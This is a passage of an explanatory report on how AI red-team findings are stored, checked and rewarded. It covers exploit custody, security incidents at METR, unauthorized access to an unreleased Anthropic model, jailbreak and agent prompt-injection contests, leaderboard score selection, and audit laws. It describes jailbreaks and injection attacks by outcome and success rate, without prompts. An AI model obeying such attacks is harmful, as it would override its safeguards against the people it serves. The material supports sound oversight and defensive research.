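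Zhao denies any involvement. According to Threatpost, he told MIT Technology Review that he couldn't remember who had received the code after his win. If he is telling the truth, an exploit that could take over any iPhone changed hands without a written record. The organisers of Pwn2Own, the international contest that Chinese teams used to enter, report each flaw to the company concerned so it can fix the flaw before the details come out, as 9to5Mac's *China secretly used an award-winning iPhone hack to spy on Uyghur Muslims* (2021) explains. The Tianfu Cup evidently had no reliable process for doing the same.

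The host country's motives mattered too. In 2017 the head of Qihoo 360 complained that flaws "can no longer be used" once they become public, and argued they should stay in China for their strategic value. A contest record would not have stopped a government that wanted the exploit for itself. Pwn2Own's rule is not a complete safeguard either. Attackers in July 2025 used a SharePoint flaw that had been demonstrated there in May. The contest can hand a flaw over properly but cannot control who learns of it during the repair.

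### Two near-misses at METR

METR tests unreleased models for several developers, so attackers have a reason to break into its computers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. An unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. METR checks candidates' backgrounds before hiring them and rehearses awkward questions with new staff. It also keeps a log of slips. Some slips are easy to make, such as revealing a secret in a meeting title shown on the screen outside a room, or by telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model.

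METR published that description in February. In March, according to METR (2026), a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held one of METR's API keys, a code that identifies a program to a model provider. The researcher had left an AI to write most of the app, and an error in it silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server, took the key and used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks.

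METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and often produce spurious error messages. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no large bill to raise concern. But the researcher had no access to unreleased models or secret records, and METR found no sign that the attacker got beyond the one key. Need-to-know limits worked even though the researcher had put the key on a machine outside METR's control.

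In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to the newest models, were probing METR's public websites. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a system for querying a database of test results, and a bug made it possible to read unpublished results. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly put some output from sensitive models into it. METR took the system offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later with the bug still there. METR believes the hackers tried the system in passing but didn't find the bug.

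An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. An outsider who was free to examine METR's public systems had therefore done more to protect its secrets than its own staff had. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. Before publishing its account, METR showed it to several AI companies and made minor wording changes at their suggestion.

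### Claude Mythos and a contractor's login

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos to a limited group of companies so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the offer.

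One member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that tested them, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The group used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, to guess where to find Mythos. They said they built simple websites with the model and avoided asking it about hacking, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. They also said they could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

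The story comes from one anonymous person, but Bloomberg saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no indication that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. This neither confirms nor contradicts the group's account. If the account is right, the missing control was a limit on the contractor's permission to the particular model he was there to test.

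David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his estimate that thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had access. If each of 2,000 people had a 0.1% chance of causing a leak within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%. Lindner also said that China must have gained access, but he offered no evidence beyond how easy it seemed.

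The group got access to a model, which a company can cut off by cancelling a login once it discovers the problem. Because a company can't take back a jailbreak that somebody has copied into a chat, the argument for limiting how many people have access is stronger for exploits than for models.

### A safer place for Marta's exploit

Suppose Marta's developer had prepared for this. Marta writes the exploit down once, in an encrypted store run by a custodian from the security department who doesn't test models or have a launch date to meet. The ticket in the bug tracker lists the kind of harm, the grade and the model version, but not the prompt. Several hundred employees can still see that the model writes convincing fraud letters and who is responsible for fixing it.

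The engineer who will make the repair asks for the exploit, and both the custodian and a manager outside the product team have to agree. He receives a copy marked as his, which expires once a separate tester confirms the repair. Marta's firm deletes its own copy. If anyone wants to publish the exploit or send it to another company, a third official who neither found it nor stores it decides.

Six people can then read the exploit: Marta, her three colleagues, the custodian and the engineer. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of a leak in that time is about 6%, compared with 95% for a tracker with 300 readers.

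The roles are separate because their holders are tempted in different ways. A tester who has found something clever would like to show it to people who can appreciate it, an engineer wants easy access to the file, and the head of a product may want no record at all. None of them should decide alone who else may have the exploit.

Two-person approval would have made Williams's thefts harder, because he would have had to persuade or deceive a colleague each time. It works only if the colleague can refuse, so a junior employee who signs whatever the general manager sends him provides no protection. Requiring a second approval also causes delay, so the developer needs enough approvers that one is available when a jailbreak is spreading on a Saturday night.

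Traceable copies differ slightly from one recipient to the next, so a leaked copy shows which recipient it came from. Microsoft might have used them to learn whether one of its members had leaked. But Williams removed the details that identified him and his employer before he sent the code, and a thief can reword a jailbreak, which is often only a few sentences long. Marking copies mainly discourages people from carelessly forwarding a file.

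Deletion dates limit how long each person holds a copy. The developer could keep one encrypted copy to check the repair later and delete the rest. It can't delete what Marta remembers, and she may remember all of a short jailbreak.

Vetting lowers *p*, but less than one might hope. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, whose staff presumably go through stricter checks than any AI company could impose. Money or resentment can change people after a background check, so METR checks people at the start and then periodically reviews who has access. Strict vetting would also shut out hobbyists like Ines, and perhaps researchers from countries where records are hard to confirm.

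All this would be excessive for most jailbreaks. If anyone with $300 and a weekend can break a model's safeguards, keeping the exploit in a vault protects very little and mostly slows repairs. FireEye's stolen tools were similarly of limited use to the thief, because many of them could already be downloaded. The full procedure makes sense for an exploit that took experts months to find, works across several companies' models and could help someone kill people. Marta's letters probably need something in between.

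### What outsiders need to check a result

Secrecy makes a red team's claims harder to check, and a developer may welcome that for reasons unrelated to safety. The Canadian AI Safety Institute tries to reconcile secrecy with the need to check claims in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED. It belongs to a series from an international network of government institutes that also issued a joint guide to good practice in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

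The Canadian institute recommends that testers by default publish a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold details that would help an attacker, such as jailbreak methods and questions about building weapons, as well as test questions that developers might train on. Developers may need the full details of a flaw to fix it, and trusted bodies such as government institutes may see sensitive material if they have a reason to. The public gets a description of how the testers built and checked the test, perhaps with harmless made-up examples.

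Applied to Marta's finding, the scheme might look like this:

| Information | Public | Vetted outsiders | Repair team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm, grade and reasons for the grade | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version, active safeguards, hours of testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of attempts and successes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General idea behind the jailbreak | Only if a reader couldn't rebuild it | Yes | Yes |
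| Prompts and complete answers | No | Only those who rerun the test | Until someone confirms the repair |

The fourth row is the hardest to apply because describing the idea behind a jailbreak may give away most of the attack, whereas a software flaw can be described publicly without revealing how to exploit it. The Canadian institute therefore wants testers to consider what a reader could infer from a report before they publish it. In practice, this means asking someone skilled to try to rebuild the attack from the draft.

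The third row gives Marta's seven successes in ten attempts, for which a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. From these counts, a reader can tell that the model often fails and that the exact rate is very uncertain, without seeing the prompt. The institute asks for such intervals in almost all evaluations.

Outsiders can also check a finding without receiving the exploit. A second team that knows the kind of harm, the model version and the hours spent can look for its own way to make the model write fraud letters, for example. If it succeeds, it has confirmed the weakness and shown that the repair must cover more than one wording. If it fails, the first team may still be right, and somebody will have to rerun the original prompt. The developer would then add one or two vetted people to the list of those who hold the prompt, which is much better than publishing it.

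*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into a checklist for the reports developers publish with their models. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Among other things, a report should give an example question and answer, explain who graded the answers and how often the graders agreed, and name the safeguards that were active. The report should also state which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation.

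Some of these items, such as an example question about nerve agents, are dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer leave such details out if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. Without this condition, a company could withhold embarrassing details and cite safety as the reason. They note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

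STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, so a thorough account of a poor test could still score well. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks and treat red-teaming as a different method, though many of the same questions apply. A red-team version would need additional questions, such as how many hours the testers spent and what they were not allowed to try. Several co-authors work at METR and SecureBio, which could gain work or influence as the independent third party, so a developer's choice of that party raises the problems that came up with Marta's firm.

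The third party also has to hold the exploit, at least while it checks the report. If three of its staff read Marta's prompts, the number of holders rises from six to nine and the yearly chance of a leak rises from about 6% to about 9%. The added risk seems worth accepting to have someone outside the company see the evidence when the developer would like to call a severe finding moderate.

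## Contests, leaderboards and prizes

Three vetted outsiders can check Marta's exploit fairly safely, but they are too few to search for everything she missed. A contest can bring in thousands of testers within days, and the organiser pays only the winners. The entrants come from different countries and trades, so they try things a small team would not think of.

Contest entrants produce more of whatever the rules reward. They have reasons to submit many easy variants of one trick, to choose outputs that look shocking in a screenshot, and to announce them before anyone has fixed the flaw. A sponsor that also built the model would most like to announce that thousands of hackers tried to break it and failed.

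Contest entrants spend much of their effort on easy targets. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with eleven set tasks. Of the 217 entrants who solved at least one task, 213 (98%) solved the introductory task and 74 (34%) solved the final one, which 47 never opened. That is normal for a training event, but an organiser hoping to discover new flaws would have received nearly three times as many solutions to the easiest task as to the hardest.

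### DEF CON in 2023 and 2024

The first large public contest was the DEF CON event of August 2023. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, entrants had 50 minutes to work on a board of 21 tasks, seven judges scored the results, and the winners got a graphics card. The entrants attacked models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 participants and 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702.

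ITPro Today reports that 76% of submissions on arithmetic errors succeeded, as did 61% of those on false geography. The chatbots were much harder to trick into breaking their own rules. Unless harder tasks earned enough extra points to make up for the difference, a contestant with 50 minutes did better to collect arithmetic errors than to look for anything dangerous. The event's report had authors from Google and Cohere, so two of the companies being tested helped write the reassuring finding about rules, though it may still be correct.

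CSET (2024) called the 2024 event "less flashy and more procedural". *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Entrants had to write a report showing that OLMo did not live up to its model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. A panel judged each report by its significance, its evidence and whether the behaviour contradicted the card. Entrants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

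Many of the first reports contained a single prompt and a single bad answer. One bad answer proves little about a model that, according to its card, should refuse 95% of toxic questions, because that rate allows for some failures. During the first day the panel therefore set two payouts, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The $50 payout "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that people could mass-produce, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying it for jailbreaks.

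One security engineer was frustrated first by the refusal to accept single prompts and then by the new restriction. He stayed, learned to show systematic failures, and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

The prize for the best single submission went to someone who showed that OLMo would confidently summarise laws that do not exist, such as an invented food-hygiene bill. The winner recalls in an account for CSET that they submitted eight prompts, heard from the judges that the claim needed twenty, and wrote twelve more. The Allen Institute then changed the model card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice.

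The judges worked for the Allen Institute and for UL Research Institutes, which helped run OLMo's safety programme, so the vendor was grading complaints about its own model. Several arrangements limited the potential harm. Volunteers helped entrants argue their case, and AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* promised independent experts to mediate disputes. The software also recorded every prompt and answer, so no entrant could submit ten failures and hide ninety refusals. But on the second day the organisers accepted only English submissions, because the judges had struggled to grade Japanese and Korean. This excluded every flaw that appears only in other languages.

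### Gray Swan's contests for AI agents

Gray Swan, the company Zico Kolter co-founded, runs the largest contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents (programs that can act on a user's behalf by making purchases or opening records). They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

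The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and their models were among the targets. An AI system judged each submission first, and experts from the UK government's AI Security Institute were available for appeals. The institute was also a sponsor, but it had no model among the targets.

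A follow-up contest drew 464 people, who made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To stop everyone from attacking the model with the weakest reputation, the organisers hid the models' names and randomised which one each entrant saw first. Most models had 130 to 160 different attackers.

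The results show that a simple count of successful attacks can be misleading. The largest group of near-identical attacks contained 63 successes, all from one person. They worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so they are some evidence of how widely the weakness had spread, but they are not 63 separate findings. A count also gives the same credit for breaking a weak model as a strong one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model worked on Opus.

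Gray Swan withheld most of the working attacks. After the 2025 contest, it planned to keep its leaderboard private to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. After the follow-up, it published its testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open ones, while the British and American government institutes received everything. OpenAI would therefore not receive an attack that an entrant had tried only on Gemini, even if it would also work on GPT-5. Ines had the same difficulty with Alder and Cedar, but here two public bodies hold the full set and could warn the other developers.

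Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the follow-up paper, which ranks their employers' models. Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, is a senior author. Anthropic's models ranked above OpenAI's, so the ranking doesn't obviously favour OpenAI, but an outsider can't rerun most of the attacks to check. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents.

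### When the sponsor made the model

OpenAI opened a $500,000 challenge to red-team gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, on the same day that it released the model, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and drew more than 5,900 people, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). *Red‑Teaming Challenge* explains that each team could submit at most five distinct issues, each with a reproducible report, which removed the reward for submitting many variants of one flaw. Judges considered how severe, broad, new and reproducible each finding was, and ten teams won $50,000 each.

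Three of the seven judges worked at OpenAI, including its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The others included people from Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI also supplied the model, the money and the list of topics. The model, gpt-oss-20b, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and keep it, so OpenAI could not repair copies already in use if entrants found flaws.

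In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, red-teaming researcher Jen Weedon (2025) praises OpenAI for asking outsiders to look for flaws but questions the contest's focus on flaws nobody had reported before. She points out that it gave little attention to familiar harms such as misinformation. Entrants therefore gain nothing by reporting a known flaw that the developer has left unrepaired. Weedon also wants OpenAI to publish which findings led to changes, because without that, she writes, outsiders can't distinguish safety work from "accountability theater".

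Anthropic's contest illustrates how the closing date can determine the headline result. The company had built filters to stop Claude from helping with chemical and other weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a first, private round, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Under Anthropic's definition, a method that got nine of the ten answers was a failure. Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, objected that a partial jailbreak would also have revealed worrying gaps.

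Anthropic then opened a revised system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. If the contest had closed two days earlier, Anthropic could have truthfully announced that nobody had beaten the system. It let the contest run, reported that the system had been beaten, and paid the four winners a total of $55,000, more than it had promised. Anthropic announced the prizes only on 5 February, so the money may have attracted the winners or kept them working, but the dates alone are not enough to tell.

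Anthropic itself decided which jailbreaks were universal and called one of the four borderline. It did publish the faults of its automatic grader, which refused to grade about 1% of submissions and 10% of those on the fourth question.

### Forty small flaws or one large one

Suppose a contest to find flaws in a shop's AI assistant has a $10,000 prize pool, and only two entrants, Olek and Ruth, find anything. Olek discovers that the assistant can be rude to customers and submits 40 differently worded prompts that make it rude. Ruth finds one way to make it send a customer's home address to a stranger. In the last row of the table, a minor flaw earns 1 point, a moderate one 4 and a severe one 16, and entrants share the pool in proportion to their points.

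| Scoring rule | Olek's points | Ruth's points | Olek receives | Ruth receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every successful submission | 40 | 1 | $9,756 | $244 |
| Every distinct flaw | 1 | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Every distinct flaw, weighted by severity | 1 | 16 | $588 | $9,412 |

Fixed prices can cause the same problem. At DEF CON's first-day rates, forty accepted single prompts would have earned $2,000, while one systematic failure would have earned $500.

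Organisers can also use scores to choose future testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that 457 people tried to produce as many violations as possible in a 2024 contest with the US standards agency NIST, and that the organisers chose the red team for their next event from the 30 highest scorers. Under such a rule, Olek would be invited back and Ruth might not be.

Either of the lower rows works only if someone decides that Olek's 40 wordings are one flaw. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies from their statistics by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text, but changing a comma changes the fingerprint, so all 40 would have been counted separately. They write that they did not know the right way to merge attempts that share only a strategy. A better test is whether one repair stops all 40, though nobody can apply it until there is a repair.

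Olek's variants are also useful. Marta's developer closed her ticket after blocking one wording, and 39 more wordings would have exposed the mistake. The DEF CON judges handled this well by asking for twenty prompts in support of one claim about legal advice, so the variants counted as evidence for a single finding rather than twenty separate ones.

Severity weights give the grader more power. If a judge who works for the shop lowers the flaw Ruth found from severe to moderate, her prize falls to $8,000 and the shop can report that the contest found no severe flaws.

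Ruth may not look for severe flaws even if the weights are generous, because she has to do the work before she knows whether she'll find one. If a severe flaw pays $5,000 and she has a 5% chance of finding one in 60 hours, she can expect about $4 an hour. Olek, who needs two hours to find a minor flaw worth $50, makes $25 an hour even after the judges merge his 40 wordings.

### The best of 27 versions

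Developers also compete for high leaderboard scores. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies like to advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

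Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if no version is better than the others. If all 27 versions had a true score of 1,300 points, and luck in the questions and voters gave each measured score a standard deviation of 20, the highest of the 27 would be about 40 points too high on average, and the highest of ten about 31. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the gain is real, but readers who see one score and don't know about the other 26 can't tell how much.

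The same companies also got more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received about 20% and 19% of it, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for about 30%. In their experiment, training a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such training may fit a model to Arena voters' preferences without making it more useful elsewhere.

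"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposes that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently, limit private versions to perhaps three at a time, and show models from different kinds of developer more fairly. It also proposes that the site remove old models evenly and announce each removal. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers about how rarely its own model appeared. They disclose this, and that they submitted private versions themselves to measure the effect.

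A developer could select its red-team results in the same way. If each exercise has a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw, a company that runs ten has a 97% chance that at least one finds no serious flaw (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and it can publish that one. Registering every exercise before it starts would prevent this, because readers would know to ask about the other nine.

### Which remedies have organisers tried?

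Organisers have tried most of the obvious remedies, though usually one or two at a time. For example, a 2026 contest in attacking the AI models that steer cars required technical reports, and the organisers reviewed them before finalising the ranking. After the review, they struck out the scores of two leading teams, according to *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026). Because the ranking was not yet final, they did not have to take back a title.

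| Remedy | Has anyone tried it? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | Gray Swan removed exact copies from its statistics, and OpenAI capped the number of issues per team | A way to merge reworded attacks |
| Pay for coverage | In part: Gray Swan rewarded first breaks and spread entrants across models | Prizes for searching neglected topics |
| Pay for well-documented failures | Not in the contests described here | A trial |
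| Use judges without a stake | In part: a government institute handled appeals for Gray Swan in 2025 | Independence from the first verdict onwards |
| Delay credit | The 2026 driving contest waited for a review of reports | Waiting until somebody has repaired the flaw |
| Withhold prompts | Gray Swan, in both contests | A way to warn every affected developer |
| Publish the number of attempts | Anthropic and Gray Swan | The skill of the testers and what they left out |

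Paying for failed attempts would address Ruth's problem. An organiser could assign her a topic, such as customers' addresses, and pay $500 for a careful record of what she tried, whether or not it worked. The organiser could use logs like DEF CON's to check that she had done the work. But an open offer would attract people who let an AI program generate sixty hours' worth of plausible attempts, so these payments would work better with a limited number of chosen entrants.

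AI has made worthless reports easy to produce. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, and that HackerOne paused another programme in March 2026. Using AI judges doesn't necessarily help. In one of the paper's trials, more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a flaw that did not exist, and a single practical test disproved it. Contests should therefore pay only for flaws that the judges can reproduce.

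Whether organisers publish or withhold prompts depends on what the entrants were trying to extract. In a 2024 contest, entrants tried to extract a made-up secret that other teams had told a model to guard. The organisers released all 137,063 chats with the entrants' prior consent, according to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024). Researchers can therefore check the claims about that contest, which they can't do for most of Gray Swan's contests. The release still carried some risk, because the same methods might work on something more valuable than a made-up secret.

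The number of attempts is useful only to readers who know how to interpret it. A common rule of thumb is that if *n* independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. Anthropic counted more than 300,000 chats in its public contest. If people sent them at an even pace, about 214,000 had failed by the end of the fifth day, which suggests a success rate below 1 in 70,000. Yet four entrants succeeded in the next two days. The rule fails here because attempts by people who learn from their mistakes aren't independent, and because someone who finds a universal jailbreak can immediately reuse it.

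A robustness claim should include how long the best testers worked, what they knew and when an attack first succeeded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures robustness by the estimated cost of reliably breaking each model's safeguards. A buyer can more easily compare a criminal's budget with a cost of $300 than with a success rate of 0.5%, though the cost will fall as attackers share methods.

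The instructions given to testers also affect the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which they varied the written instructions but kept the attacking AI and its method the same. Very broad and very specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with more successes, and those that defined the harm with fewer. An organiser could therefore make a model look safer by rewriting the instructions, so Feffer and colleagues want them published with the results. The attackers in the study were AI programs, and people competing for money may respond differently.

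Replacing contestants with AI would remove the contestants' incentive to seek publicity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI has built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to harden its own models and considers it too effective to release. But OpenAI chooses GPT-Red's targets and decides who sees the results, so the developer's conflict of interest remains.

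### Recognition as pay

Most contestants could fairly object to any plan to reduce publicity, because recognition is their only reward. Prize money averaged about $85 per entrant in OpenAI's challenge, about $86 in each of the two Gray Swan contests, and $15 at DEF CON in 2024, but it isn't divided equally. Four winners took all of Anthropic's $55,000, which averaged about $15 for each hour that people spent on its public contest.

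A good ranking can be worth much more than the prize. Croft says in *AI Red Teaming* that Gray Swan has hired four full-time employees, nine contractors and an intern from among its contestants. Bugcrowd, which handled reports at DEF CON in 2024, gives people with a good record access to better programmes. For a student without a degree from a famous university, or a hobbyist in a country with few AI jobs, a public ranking may be the only reference an employer will look at. Companies also benefit, as Holistic AI did when it used its prize in OpenAI's challenge to advertise its AI governance product.

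If organisers hide the names or keep the results secret for a year, some of these people will stop entering and others will post their jailbreaks online to get noticed. The early $50 payments at DEF CON suggest that even small, quick recognition can keep a tester working until he finds something better. This evidence is one tester's story, told by the organisers, but it fits the complaints about permanent non-disclosure agreements.

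Organisers can credit a finder before they publish the details of the flaw. On the day the judges confirm Ruth's finding, the organisers could announce that she has found a severe privacy flaw, giving the date and the judges' grade but not the shop's name or her method. She could show the notice to an employer immediately. Once the shop repairs the flaw, the organisers would publish a fuller description and pay the second half of her prize. If the shop hasn't repaired it by an agreed date, she would get the money anyway, because otherwise the shop could reduce her pay by doing nothing.

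## Laws and standards that check the testers

Anyone can call themselves an AI tester and sell a report to a developer. Nobody vetted Marta's firm before it attacked the chat model or could have stopped it from taking another client if its report had been worthless. In 2026 American lawmakers began to change this. Some of their rules make developers hire an outsider and others govern who may do the work, though few do both.

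### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The main duties in the law, SB 315, apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Cooley, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an outside auditor every year.

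The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, which includes following its own published safety framework, and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't have to attack the model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the final law, the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor can therefore check that a promised red-team exercise took place. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York already require such a description but not an audit.

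The auditor's report must assess internal controls in detail, so if Marta's developer were large enough for this law to apply, the auditor might notice that the head of safety had graded a finding that threatened her own launch. The forged letters themselves would matter little to the audit, because the engrossed text defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ines's nerve-agent jailbreak would probably meet that definition.

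Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. For individual members of the audit team, the engrossed text only requires the report to list any conflicts of interest. A member who owned shares in the developer could apparently stay on the team if the report mentioned it.

The state doesn't approve auditors, and the engrossed text contains no penalty for bad auditors. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to get an independent audit, and up to $3 million for later violations. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The same fines apply to developers that break their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to promise less in them.

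The developer may also redact trade secrets and some other material from the audit report before the state receives it, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. An employee who thinks the redactions hide a violation is protected from retaliation for telling the attorney general, but the engrossed text doesn't extend this protection to telling the auditor.

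### The rules side by side

California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with a few IVOs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit of large developers and add a stricter assessment for very large ones. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July.

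The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice that helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers very large websites and search engines, not AI developers as such, but Cooley sees the Illinois audit as part of the same trend.

| Rule | Who must have an outside check | Who approves the tester | Highest fine for the developer | What the check covers |
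|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Procedure |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | None | Risks of an AI system, so it can include red-teaming |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | The same agency keeps the register | None | Procedure |
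| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection | None for staying out | AI systems, against the state's risk standards |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), yearly audit | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Nobody | $1 million per violation per day | Procedure |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), IVO assessment | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Commerce Department | $10 million for defying an emergency order | Whether safeguards are adequate, so it can include red-teaming |
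| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | Nobody | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if higher, for breaching the AI Act | Tests of the model, including red-teaming |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Sites with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Nobody | 6% of worldwide turnover | Mostly procedure |

The figure for emergency orders comes from *HR9925*, PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. Such an order could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

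Of these rules, only the European code expects outsiders to test the model itself by default. A signatory may skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the signatory has searched properly for a qualified tester and found none. The second exception is realistic while testers are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

The fines vary widely. For a company with a turnover of $500 million, a 6% fine is $30 million, thirty times the Illinois maximum for a first violation. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would reach the same sum after thirty days.

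| Rule | What independence means | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest in either direction | Developer; the fee can't depend on the result |
| California SB 813 | No operational or management dependence, and control over its own conclusions | The assessed company may pay market rates, on the same condition |
| California AB 1405 | No interest likely to impair objectivity, no auditing of one's own work, limits on changing jobs | The client may pay a reasonable fee |
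| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | As in Illinois | As in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Independence from the AI industry | Developer hires the IVO, which must report its sources of funding |
| EU Code of Practice | No dependence on the developer, and freedom to reach its own conclusions | Usually the developer |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | No related consulting for a year before and after, and at most ten years in a row | Platform; the fee can't depend on the result |

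None of the rules in this second table stops the company under test from choosing its tester, so a tester can still win repeat business by writing a mild report. The European limit of ten consecutive years is also very long for AI, given that ChatGPT is four years old.

### Approval without a duty to be tested

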